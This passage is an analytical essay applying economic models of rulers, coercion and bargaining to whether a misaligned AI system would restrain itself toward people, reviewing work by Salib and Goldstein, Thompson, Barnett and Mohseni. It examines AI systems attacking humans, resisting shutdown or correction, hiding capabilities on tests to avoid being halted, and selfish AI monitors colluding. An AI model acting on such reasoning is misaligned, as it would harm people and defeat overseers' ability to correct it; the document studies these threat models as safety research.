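Everything so far assumes that the ruler cares about next year's taxes. Suppose the subjects have produced 50, expecting him to take half, and he seizes all of it. They stop trusting him and from then on produce only 5 a year, which he also takes. If he values a unit received next year at δ units now, and discounts each later year by the same factor, taking half each year is worth 25 ÷ (1 − δ) to him and seizing everything is worth 50 + 5δ ÷ (1 − δ).

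A patient ruler with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 values the taxes at 250 and the seizure at 95, so he keeps taxing. If δ is 0.5, the taxes are worth 50 and the seizure 55, so he takes everything. He switches at a δ of about 0.56. Thompson's general condition for restraint is that the discounted loss of future takings must be at least as large as the immediate gain from stealing.

Even a patient ruler can end up below that point. If he thinks he has an even chance of losing power each year, he should value next year's income at no more than half its amount. Olson expected an autocrat to confiscate any asset that would bring in less tax during his remaining time in power than it is worth now. A mill worth 100 that yields 12 a year in tax is safe from a ruler who expects to stay for twenty years, but not from one who expects to last for five. A ruler who expects to lose power soon also gains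 by defaulting on his debts and printing money, and one with no future to consider has the same incentives as a roving bandit.

Subjects know that an impatient ruler may seize their property, and no judge in the country can hold him to a promise not to. They therefore invest less than they would if they were sure their property was safe. Even a patient ruler can suffer from this, because his subjects may fear that he or his successor will be impatient. Olson thought this fear was one reason why subjects might sincerely wish a king a long life, and why hereditary succession lasted so long even though a king's son is rarely the best person for the job.

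In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Tyler Cowen questions whether real dictators try to maximise revenue. He suggests that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power or something more idiosyncratic. A dictator may also resist reforms that would make his subjects richer and freer, for fear that they would then overthrow him. Olson has a partial answer to the first point. He thought that dictators spend most heavily on military power, prestige and conquest, all of which require revenue, so a dictator who wants power still needs productive subjects. This does not protect the neighbours he conquers. The fear of overthrow is harder to answer, because it gives an insecure ruler a reason to keep his subjects poor even when this reduces his own revenue.

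### Why needing workers more can increase coercion

Olson observed that hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to justify guarding him. On this view, people became worth enslaving once their labour became more productive.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who pays a worker if the work succeeds and can punish him if it fails. The worker accepts the terms only if refusing would be worse. The employer can also spend money on force, such as armed guards, which makes refusing worse and so lets the employer offer less.

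In a made-up example of the model, the harvest succeeds 30 per cent of the time if the worker makes a low effort, and the employer has to promise him 20 for a success. High effort raises the chance to 70 per cent, but the employer has to promise 50. Guards cost 4 and let the employer cut either promise by 10. He saves that 10 only when the harvest succeeds, so the guards save him an average of 3 with low effort and 7 with high effort. The table gives his expected profit.

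| Employer's plan | Crop worth 60 | Crop worth 70 | Crop worth 70, outside option better by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort, no guards | **12** | 15 | **12** |
| Low effort, guards | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| High effort, no guards | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| High effort, guards | 10 | **17** | 10 |

When the crop is worth 60, the employer does best with low effort and no guards. When its price rises to 70, he needs the worker's effort more and hires guards. The greater need for labour leads to more coercion because force saves him more when he demands more work.

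In the last column, the worker's outside option is better by 10, so the employer has to promise him 10 more for a success under every plan. That adds 7 to the expected cost of high effort but only 3 to that of low effort. The employer therefore goes back to asking for low effort, and the guards are no longer worth their cost. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that better outside options reduce coercion, because coercion is less profitable when high effort is more expensive to obtain.

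A shortage of workers may encourage coercion by raising the price of what they produce, but it may also discourage coercion by improving their prospects elsewhere. Historians have long disagreed over which effect was stronger under serfdom. In one model of coerced labor, coercion makes people work more, but it always harms the worker more than it benefits the employer.

### What the weaker side needs

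The stronger side's dependence on people protects them from exploitation when they can withhold what it wants. The ruler in the tax example stopped at 50 per cent only because his subjects produced less as he took more. If output were proportional to the square of the share they kept, his best rate would be a third. If they had to produce the same amount whatever he took, he could take everything beyond what kept them alive and working.

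Withholding can work even against someone who has only one chance to steal. Thompson draws on a study of banditry in west central Africa to point out that nobody can steal goods that do not yet exist. People who produce only enough to live on leave a thief little to take, so he may do better by paying them in advance to produce more. States try something similar when they threaten to cut off a trading partner's supplies. But withholding also hurts whoever does it, so a worker with no savings can't keep it up for long.

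Being able to leave also protects a partner. In the bargaining example, a second buyer raised the workshop's share from 50 to 60. Emerson noted that other jobs reduce an employee's dependence on the present employer if they are easy to take up, and that having to travel makes them harder to take up. Thompson argues that even a thief too strong to punish will take less if his victims can move to the territory of a rival who steals less. But the rivals must be willing to compete. If neighbouring lords agree to send back each other's runaways, a peasant gains nothing from having several lords nearby.

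People who are easy to replace individually may be impossible to replace as a group. Suppose ten workers produce 100 for an employer, any nine could produce 96, and none of them has anywhere else to work. Each worker who bargains alone can withhold only 4 and gets half of that, so the ten receive 20 in total. If they refuse to work except as a group, they bargain over the whole 100 and receive 50, or 5 each. Emerson treated this kind of collective bargaining as one way unequal relationships become more balanced, and read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a demand for it.

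A worker who organises the others, like a household that polices the lake, does the work but gets only a share of the benefit. Olson thought this was why subjects rarely overthrow a dictator. Ten workers might manage to organise, since each can see whether the others are doing their part, but a million peasants usually can't. The stronger side also has more reason to prevent the weaker side from uniting than any single member has to start the effort. Each of the ten workers would gain 3 if they united, while the employer would gain 30 by keeping them apart.

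## Models in which trade restrains an advanced AI system

An AI system that needed people to build its computers and run its power stations could have a reason to keep them alive even if it cared nothing for them, like a ruler who lives off his subjects' work. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein hope for more than people's survival. They argue that if AI systems could own property and enforce contracts, both they and people would gain more by trading than by fighting.

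These models concern a misaligned AI system that can plan strategically and has moderate power. Misaligned means that it pursues goals people don't want. Moderate power covers the wide range between systems that people can reliably switch off and systems that could reliably overpower humanity. In this range, a fight would be dangerous for both sides.

### The conflict under present law

Today an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain it, and the courts and police would back the company against anyone who interfered. Suppose a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent. A replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent would be worth much more to the company, so the company has good reason to switch the first one off. The company also owns all of the system's time and earnings, so the system can't use either to pursue its own goals.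 The system therefore has reason to resist, and to disable everyone who might come to the company's aid, including governments.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and an AI system can each attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The system attacks by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Each side would want its attack to be final, because an opponent that survived could strike back.

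| | People attack | People ignore the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System attacks** | 1,000 each | System 5,000, people 0 |
| **System ignores people** | System 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the system, it gets 5,000 by attacking them and 3,000 by ignoring them. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. The system does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

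The payoff numbers are made up, and Salib and Goldstein say that only their order matters. That order comes from assuming that the winner takes whatever survives, that striking is much better than being struck, and that a war between two prepared sides destroys the most. They accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, such as one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model therefore shows what might help if people and AI systems were in this position, but not that they will be.

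A right not to be deleted might keep the system from attacking, whereas threats of punishment wouldn't, since a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Suppose that with such a right, people can still make the system work almost entirely for them, which gives them 3,500 and the system 1,500. The system then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would give it 1,000, and people do better than by leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

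This peace is fragile, however. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the system and the people exploiting it would have only 3,999 to share. The system would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so no division could satisfy both. The peace also depends on continued exploitation, because if people stopped, the system could gain by attacking. And people would otherwise keep whatever the right gives the system, so it has reason to doubt that they will go on honouring that right.

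### Many small trades

Trade doesn't have this last problem, because both sides gain from it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 1 if they do nothing and 3 if they complete a sale. Without an enforceable contract, either could cheat and get 5 while the other got nothing, so neither would risk trading. If the victim can sue, each ends up with 2 after a breach, and both do best by keeping the bargain.

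An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. At present, the other party could refuse to provide it, and the system's owner could confiscate whatever the system earned. Contract rights would therefore be of little use without property rights. The system would also need the right to sue for deliberate damage under tort law, because otherwise people could dictate the terms by threatening to destroy it. Companies already have all of these rights, although they aren't human.

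A contract not to attack would be unenforceable if either side broke it and won, because no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce a contract for one vaccine, and then for another, so each side can build up what it wants gradually without having to seize everything at once.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 from a single trade and 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. Trade can be repeated, but a successful attack ends the relationship. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade becomes the better choice after 1,667 trades, when each side has earned 5,001.

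That figure leaves out discounting. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. For many agents this is wrong. If an agent values each trade at δ times the one before, an endless series is worth

3 ÷ (1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a δ of 0.999 the whole series is worth 3,000, and no number of extra trades can raise it. How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, 0.9994 per trade comes to about 0.80 a year, so a moderately patient agent would pass. With one trade a year, almost nobody would.

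A chance that trade will end has the same effect, as it does for the ruler who might lose power. If each trade has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the last, the series is again worth only 3,000. The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it would lose all its earlier earnings. A real attacker would probably keep much of them, in which case only future trade would count. A system that had already made 10,000 trades but expected only 100 more would then be weighing 300 against 5,000, and its long history of friendly trade would not protect people.

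Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other. If one attacks while the other is still trading, the trader gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their solution is a "stag hunt", a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does, but by defecting if the other defects. Let *V* be the value of lasting trade and *p* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is worth *p* × *V*, and attacking is worth 5,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*), so trading is better when

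*p* > 1,000 ÷ (*V* − 4,000).

If trade is worth 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will not attack. The required confidence falls to just over 50 per cent if trade is worth 6,000, and to just over 10 per cent if it is worth 14,000. Trade can therefore keep the peace between suspicious parties, but 1,667 trades are not enough, because trade has to be worth far more than an attack.

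Salib and Goldstein think the law could supply some of the missing trust. If people granted these rights early, while AI systems were still too weak to demand them, they would be giving up the chance to exploit those systems, which would be good evidence that they meant to trade. An AI system would find it harder to reassure people in the same way. A weak system may keep its contracts only because it has no better choice, so its honesty is weak evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

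### Peace and its terms

Salib and Goldstein compare their result with the peace they see between trading states, citing studies that link trade to fewer wars. As in the model, no court could punish a state for destroying another, so only what it would lose by attacking can restrain it. But most wars leave both states standing and able to trade again, whereas an attack in the model is final. The attacker has no reason to fear a hostile neighbour later, which makes attack more tempting than it usually is for a state.

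The destruction caused by war is a further reason for peace. In another of their examples, war would destroy 20 per cent of everything the two sides own, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40 per cent of the original total from a war and would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more.

The terms of a peace would change with the odds of winning a war. If the AI system had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 72 per cent of the total from a war and people could expect 8 per cent, so both sides would still do better under a peace that left people with 9 per cent. The argument for peace is as strong as before because war is just as wasteful, but people could end up very poor.

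Contract law wouldn't ensure that the two sides gain equally. In the sale that gave each side 3, the buyer paid 3 for goods she valued at 6. At a price of 4.90, the seller would get 4.90 and the buyer 1.10, barely more than the 1 she would have had without the sale, and a court would enforce that contract just as readily. Salib and Goldstein expect people to become rich through trade with AI systems if those systems urgently need what people can do. That may be right, but their model assumes the equal gains.

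### Systems that need nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein, like Noah Smith, think people could remain useful to AI systems that were better than them at everything. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. In the same way, a system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because using its chips to control repair robots would take them away from more valuable work. As Smith also acknowledged, the argument fails if the system is short of energy.

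Salib and Goldstein exclude high-power systems from their argument. They argue that such a system would risk almost nothing by attacking people and gain almost nothing by trading with them, so people would die whether or not they had given it rights.

Rights could help a moderately powerful AI system become too powerful for trade to restrain. It could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence, keep the peace while it was still vulnerable, and attack later. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law might forbid systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight and require them to report how they use their computing power. They would also deny AI systems any right to privacy or to copy themselves. A system with property has something to lose, so courts could punish it in proportion to the offence, as they do with companies. The penalty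 would have to reflect how much power the system stood to gain, since the offence might not have hurt anyone yet.

All of this requires people to be able to detect and punish violations, which becomes harder as the systems grow stronger. Salib and Goldstein still expect the rights to reduce the danger overall. They argue that without rights, conflict with a moderately powerful system is practically certain, so the worst that rights could do is delay it and make it more destructive. But conflict is practically certain only because they assume a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides would keep the peace without rights, as in some of the games they set aside, granting rights would prevent much less harm and could still make a dangerous system stronger.

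### When people can't punish the system

Thompson asks what would happen if the law had no power over an AI system. In the June 2026 version of his paper, he starts with a superintelligence that people can still punish, then removes people's protections one at a time. The system wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

The system first chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can pay to recover the zinc and punish the thief. If this costs them 30, they will do it after a theft that cost them 50, but not after one that cost them 20. The system can predict this, so it buys when stealing would do a lot of harm and steals when the harm would be small. Thompson compares this with the crime that societies tolerate because preventing all of it would be too expensive. This version of the game has only one round. If the system could steal repeatedly, people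 would have a reason to punish even a small first theft to discourage later ones.

Next the system becomes too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals that control other areas. It can steal everything, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people move what they can to a rival that takes less. Suppose that stealing everything brings 100 once and 20 a year after people leave, while skimming brings 60 every year. Skimming is at least as good if

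δ × (100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60,

so the system skims if it values next year's zinc at half of this year's or more.

The AI never buys zinc in this game, because Thompson assumes that even the 20 it could take after people had left is more than it would gain by trading. He doesn't work out how far competition would reduce the skimming. He suggests a rival might take less because it wants less zinc, is kinder, or is better at stealing. People who can leave therefore keep something, but there is no reason to think they get a fair price.

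A system with no rivals has an encompassing interest in what people produce, like the stationary bandit. With the same numbers, the condition for restraint is the same as before, but people's position after a theft changes because they have nowhere better to go.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But a durable system might put little value on people's future zinc if, for example, it expected to mine its own soon. Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems short-term preferences so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns, based on his model, that such preferences would remove the main reason for restraint in a system that nobody could control.

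In the last game the system has only one chance to take anything, so people produce only what they need to live on. The system can then pay in advance for more zinc or do something else. If buying the zinc would be worth 40 to it and doing something else would be worth 30, it pays in advance if it values a later gain at least three-quarters as much as an immediate one. People don't have to organise a strike for this to work, because anyone who produced a surplus alone would lose it.

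| What people can do | If the system is patient | If the system is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Punish theft at an acceptable cost | It buys | It buys |
| Move to a rival system | It takes part each year | It takes everything once, then people leave |
| Neither punish nor leave | It takes part each year | It takes everything, then whatever people still make |
| Hold back output from a system with one chance to take it | It pays in advance | It ignores people, who produce only enough to live on |

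Thompson says people do worse at each step, but his own payoffs don't support this. People receive the highest payoff in the game when the system pays in advance, and they lose something every year under the patient monopolist.

The last result seems too optimistic because the game leaves out some things such a strong system could do. It could take back its payment once people had delivered the zinc. People would be safer if it paid them in food or medicine, which they could use up quickly, rather than in machines. The system could also force them to work, as the employer with guards did, and then it wouldn't have to pay in advance.

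Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things together: people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient. If any one of these is missing, he argues, the system won't take everything. His second game contains an exception, since an impatient system with rivals still takes everything once before people can leave. More importantly, the system in these games only decides how much zinc to take, and killing the miners and replacing them with machines isn't one of its options. Thompson briefly discusses a system that doesn't need anything people make, and suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage it does to them, but they would have to find something it wanted.

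Thompson also raises the possibility that the system would enslave people, and accepts that this fits his model. The rational autocrat becomes a rational slave-owner, who provides food, health care and education if they raise output enough and avoids torture if it lowers output. Thompson sees this as some protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it doesn't protect people from cruelty that benefits the system. The system would also have no reason to support people who consume more than they produce, such as the very old, unless neglecting them would make others work less. Under this argument, productive people have a fair chance of staying alive but no guarantee of freedom or decent terms, and other people have even less protection.

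### Would selfish AI systems keep the law?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2024 and in later exchanges that most agents do better inside a system of law than by attacking it, whatever their goals. Fraud and violence usually fail because other people punish them. Where cheating does work, it spreads until institutions change the rules. For example, many students now cheat with ChatGPT, and schools may respond by moving work back into supervised rooms. Barnett thinks people adopted property and contracts because these institutions made cooperation easier, not because respect for them is part of human biology, and he expects selfish AI systems to adopt them for the same reason.

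The main reply to Barnett is that human law has never had to work among people who are all purely selfish. Most people never consider whether they could get away with murder, because they care about doing what the people they respect think is right. The few who lack this motive live among a large majority who will expose and punish them, sometimes against their own interests. If nearly every AI system lacked it, a police force of such systems would enforce the law only while that paid better than taking bribes. Barnett's argument works best when selfish agents are a minority living under institutions that others support, and it is much weaker if they also run those institutions.

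AI systems could also uphold the law among themselves but deny people its protection. If people had little to offer and could not defend themselves, every AI system might gain by agreeing to divide up human property, while the same courts went on settling disputes between AI systems. The AI systems' dependence on each other would then discourage them from harming each other but make it easier for them to harm people.

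Barnett's partial answer is that AI systems might want a general rule against robbing the weak, because today's strongest system may be weak compared with its successors. People who expect to grow old have a similar reason to protect the elderly. But the rule would help humans only if the AI systems believed that robbing humans set a precedent for robbing older AI systems. They could instead adopt a rule that protected only AI systems.

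Barnett also expects that as people lose influence, harming them will become easier but less worthwhile. He points out that hunter-gatherers don't stand in the way of anyone's plans today. People destroy wild animals that don't threaten them, for instance by clearing forests, but Barnett thinks humans would be safer than animals because humans can negotiate and make agreements. However, hunter-gatherers could negotiate too, and settlers in many countries still drove them off land the settlers wanted.

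Finally, Barnett accepts that AI systems might extort concessions from people, but doubts that this would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would produce so much more that people could still have a comfortable retirement. Greater wealth would make that retirement affordable but would not guarantee it. The threatened workshop ended up below its no-interaction baseline even though the two firms together earned more than enough to prevent that. Whether people got the retirement would depend on what they could still withhold, or on whether the AI systems wanted them to have it.

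## Models in which restraint ends when AI systems stop needing people

In the games of Thompson and of Salib and Goldstein, people have something the AI system wants. Mohseni analyzes what happens as the system needs people less. He measures outcomes for people against their no-interaction baseline, the life they had before AI.

### How much people have to contribute

Before AI, people have all of the world's resources, which count as one unit. Afterwards they get a share *x* and the AI system gets the rest. AI also makes people more productive, by a factor *m*, so they can live as well on less. Mohseni measures how well they do as

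1 − exp(−*m* × *x*),

which rises with their resources, but more and more slowly. Before AI, *m* and *x* are both 1, and people get about 0.63. If AI raises *m* to 5, they get the same 0.63 from a fifth of the resources. The share that keeps people as well off as before, written x_h, is therefore 0.2.

A second share, x̄, is what people need to keep working and to maintain the institutions and infrastructure that the system uses. Suppose it is 0.1. If people get less than that, the system produces a fraction θ of what it otherwise would with the same resources. θ measures the system's independence, from 0, where it can produce nothing without people, to 1, where people add nothing to its output.

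The table shows the output of a system that would produce 100 if it had all the resources and people's full help.

| Independence (θ) | Output alone | Output if people get 0.2 | Output if people get 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.85 | 85 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 80 | 90 |

At 0.6, the system gains by leaving people 0.2, even if it cares nothing for them. At 0.85 it would do better alone than by leaving them that much. In general, such a system will give up a share *x* only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ. Exchange can therefore put both sides above their no-interaction baselines only if

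θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

The larger of the two shares here is 0.2, so the limit is 0.8.

Between 0.8 and 0.9, the system still needs people, but not enough to leave them as well off as they were before AI. At 0.85, it does better by leaving people 0.1 than by working alone, so it has a reason to keep them alive and working. But they get only 0.39, about three-fifths of what they had before AI, and they would accept this only if refusing left them with even less.

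Greater capability alone does not change the limit, because a system a thousand times as capable would produce a thousand times as much in every column of the table, and the comparisons would stay the same. Mohseni assumes that more capable systems will also be more independent, because they will do all the work people do and run robots that build their chips and power stations. He accepts that AI systems might continue to depend on people if new tasks for people keep appearing.

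Independence below the limit does not guarantee that both sides will benefit. At an independence of 0.6, both sides are better off than they would be without each other if people get a share between 0.2 and 0.4, but the system would do best if people got 0.1. Mohseni uses Nash bargaining to set the division. As the system's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people end up with the least they will accept or the least that keeps them productive, whichever is more, even if the system can do nothing without them. When he solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings, exchange could have put both sides above their baselines in 62 per cent of them, but it did so in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the settings and do not measure how likely either outcome is.

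### Threats and rival suppliers

People who contribute nothing may still be able to do damage. Suppose they can destroy a fraction γ of the system's output if talks fail. The system will then give up a little to avoid this, and people can stay above their old standard of living only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

At full independence, people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the system's output. At an independence of 0.9, a tenth would be enough, because their work supplies the rest of their leverage.

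If an AI system holds back only because people can damage it, the damage they can do has to grow with the system's output. Destroying 30 units would cut output by 30 per cent when the system produces 100, but by only 3 per cent when it produces 1,000. The threat also gives the system a reason to get rid of the people making it. Mohseni doesn't count such a peace as mutualism because the system would do better if people didn't exist.

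If AI systems competed for people's help, people's share would rise, but to no more than 1 − θ. If the winning bidder gains only a tenth of its output from people, it won't bid more than a tenth of its resources for their help.

Competition between people weakens their bargaining position. Suppose an AI system can't run without a certain chip, and several countries make it equally well. Each country would rather sell cheaply than lose the sale, so they undercut one another until the seller gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The system hardly depends on any one country, even though it depends completely on the chip. The ten workers who each bargain alone have the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is a coalition that controls the whole supply.

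Such a coalition might look after only its own members. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control what the system needs, and they stay above their baseline until the system's independence passes 0.92. The other 95 per cent are already below theirs at 0.5 unless the system cares a great deal about people. But he also assumed that the majority were weaker bargainers and had more to lose from a conflict. When he gave both groups the same settings, the majority stayed above their baseline at 0.5, so those two assumptions account for the gap.

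### Comparative advantage and wages

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to doubt that people would ever become useless. A tax lawyer pays a slower accountant to do her return because her own time is worth more spent on legal work. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied this principle to computing power. In his example, which he kept when he reposted the essay about two years later, an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200, but the same computing power would produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the patient sees the human doctor. Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it.

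Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He finds that wages approach what the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work would be worth in its best other use. In the doctor example, the AI is five times as good as the human, so a fifth of its computing power could replace her. That fifth would be worth $400 an hour in engineering, so nobody would pay her more than that. If better software could do her work with a hundredth as much computing power, the ceiling would fall to $4, unless computing had become more valuable elsewhere, as Smith expects it would. The two accounts are compatible, and neither settles whether her wage would cover food and rent. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the more general point that comparative advantage means some human work keeps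 some value, but doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero, which could happen even while wages rose, if the rest of the economy grew faster. Many people might keep their jobs, and Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated, because growth doesn't depend on it and computing power has better uses. But people in such jobs could hardly bargain by threatening to stop work, since growth would continue without them. And an employer who pays a worker exactly what it would cost to replace her loses nothing if she leaves or dies, even if the job is well paid.

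In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1. In the example where the limit is 0.8, people would have to add more than a fifth of the system's output to do as well as they did before AI.

Comparative advantage also takes the trading partners as given. The tax lawyer can't turn her accountant's house and food into a faster accountant, but an AI system might be able to turn the resources that support a person into more productive machines. Suppose trading with a person earns the system 5 a day, while the land and energy that support her could run machines earning 50. The system gains from the trade, but it would gain more by replacing her. Comparative advantage would not stop it from doing so, though the law, the risk of retaliation or the cost of removing her might.

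Smith's exception for energy covers almost this case. People need energy but not chips, so AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford food. He gives the example of British India in the late 1800s, where growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the number of working horses in Britain still fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always some wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but that wage no longer covered the cost of their feed.

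In the repost, Smith describes his essay as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres may use, and he expects most governments to act before people starve. He may well be right, but then the law would be protecting people, rather than AI's need for their work. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that this arrangement could end.

### Institutions that needed people

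In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't run without them. If governments could manage without most of their citizens, they might have less reason to step in on their behalf. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear. People also steer these institutions deliberately through votes, strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much the institutions' reliance on people matters, because nobody has seen a society without it.

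In this account, people can lose influence even if no AI system attacks anyone or disobeys an order. Firms and armies automate because they expect their rivals to. People might stay comfortable as they lose influence, or they might lose so much that they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land. The state could tax those businesses and give people an income. People would then depend on the state for everything, while the state, like one funded by oil revenue, would no longer depend on their taxes.

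The argument relies heavily on historical analogy, and the history is mixed. Reliance on people has often led to forced labour and conscription. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer who needs more effort from his workers hires guards. Being needed gave people something to withhold, which automation would take away, but it did not by itself make the powerful treat them well. Elections and courts might outlast the reliance that helped to create them, but how long they would last is unknown because no society has been automated to that extent.

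### If the system no longer needs anyone

Once people have neither work to withhold nor damage to threaten, only the system's care for them can keep them above their baseline. Mohseni gives the system a weight α on people's welfare and 1 − α on its own goal. Its capability, κ, is how much of its goal it would achieve with all the resources. If people add nothing, leaving them x_h costs the system κ × x_h and gives them 0.63. It does better by sharing than by keeping everything only if

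α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ × x_h,

which means that α has to be above κx_h ÷ (κx_h + 0.63). With x_h at 0.2 and a capability of 10, the bound is 2 ÷ 2.63, or about 0.76. With a capability of 100, it is 20 ÷ 20.63, or about 0.97. The system would have to give people's welfare a little over three times the weight of its own goal in the first case, and more than thirty times in the second.

The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The bound's continued rise depends on a further assumption, which Mohseni calls insatiable goals: as the system becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to it compared with what people would get from the same unit. A system that wanted only to run one city's trains would not meet this condition. When Mohseni solved the model again with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, no combination of settings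 required an α of 0.9 or more, although 63 per cent still required some care.

Defenders of the hopeful view reply that growth will make it possible to support people with few resources. The arithmetic partly supports this. If AI made people 50 times as productive instead of 5, x_h would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the bound at a capability of 100 would drop back to 0.76. Care would not have to become nearly perfect as long as people's productivity grew as fast as the system's capability. Mohseni doubts that productivity could keep up for long, since technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point. Even if people needed very little, a fully independent system with no care for them would have no reason to provide it, because it would lose something on every unit it left them.

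Growth does help people while the system still needs them, but the benefit is limited. With x_h at 0.02, x̄ becomes the larger of the two shares, still at 0.1, so the highest independence at which exchange can work rises only from 0.8 to 0.9.

Barnett suggests that a system that needs nothing from people might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that if it could get what it wanted without taking anything people had, they would be no worse off than before AI, even though the two sides would no longer benefit each other. But even a system that wasn't hostile could make people worse off by buying the land and energy they needed at prices they couldn't match.

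How much people would lose therefore depends largely on which resources the system uses. In the model, people start with all the resources, so every unit the system gets comes from them. If it mostly used resources nobody had ever used, such as sunlight far from Earth, people might lose little. But a system with insatiable goals would want people's resources as well.

People may also want more than consumption, such as the ability to correct the system. The system then has a reason to resist, because a correction might change its goals, so some care is necessary even if those goals are modest rather than insatiable. In Mohseni's extension of the model, better oversight raises the amount of care needed because it makes correction more likely.

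### Bargaining while people can still halt development

Suppose people now get 60 a year from their dealings with an AI system, and the system gets 40. A more capable successor would produce 1,000 a year but would no longer need people, and would leave them only 50. People therefore do better by halting development. Both sides would prefer to continue development and give people 100, but people can't rely on a promise of 100 if nobody can enforce it later.

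Mohseni shows that a binding promise would solve this problem, because people would then halt development only when no deal could make both sides better off. But the promise would have to bind a system that might later outwit its enforcers. He recommends making such arrangements while people can still halt development, because later ones would reflect the system's greater bargaining power.

People can be more likely to halt AI development wastefully when the system cares moderately about them than when it doesn't care at all. In one numerical example, where α measures how much the system cares about people, they did so in 65 per cent of cases when α was 0, 86 per cent when it was 0.8, and none once it reached 0.998. The system with an α of 0.8 treated people so well at first that they had more to lose by letting it become independent.

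People also have to know when to halt a system. If they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, a capable system does better by deliberately failing their tests, provided that it gives up little by hiding its ability and is likely to succeed. In Mohseni's model, this holds whether or not the system cares about people, so catching a system hiding its ability doesn't show whether it cares. The result assumes that both kinds of system gain by continuing to run, since a system that didn't mind being halted would have no reason to hide its ability.

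### Which AI systems spread

Developers copy some versions of an AI system and drop others. Suppose versions spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A version that leaves people 0.2 of its resources keeps 0.8, while one that leaves them nothing keeps everything unless somebody catches it. If monitors catch it 30 per cent of the time and take half of what it has, it loses 0.15 on average and still spreads faster than the generous version. If they catch it 50 per cent of the time, it loses 0.25 and dies out. In Mohseni's model, the expected sanction must be at least as large as the share the generous version gives up to stop the other version from spreading faster. A sanction can be something ordinary, such as customers leaving or a developer retiring the version.

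The monitors may be AI systems themselves. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of offenders when every monitor is honest, and proportionally fewer as selfish versions spread among them. Selfish versions then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

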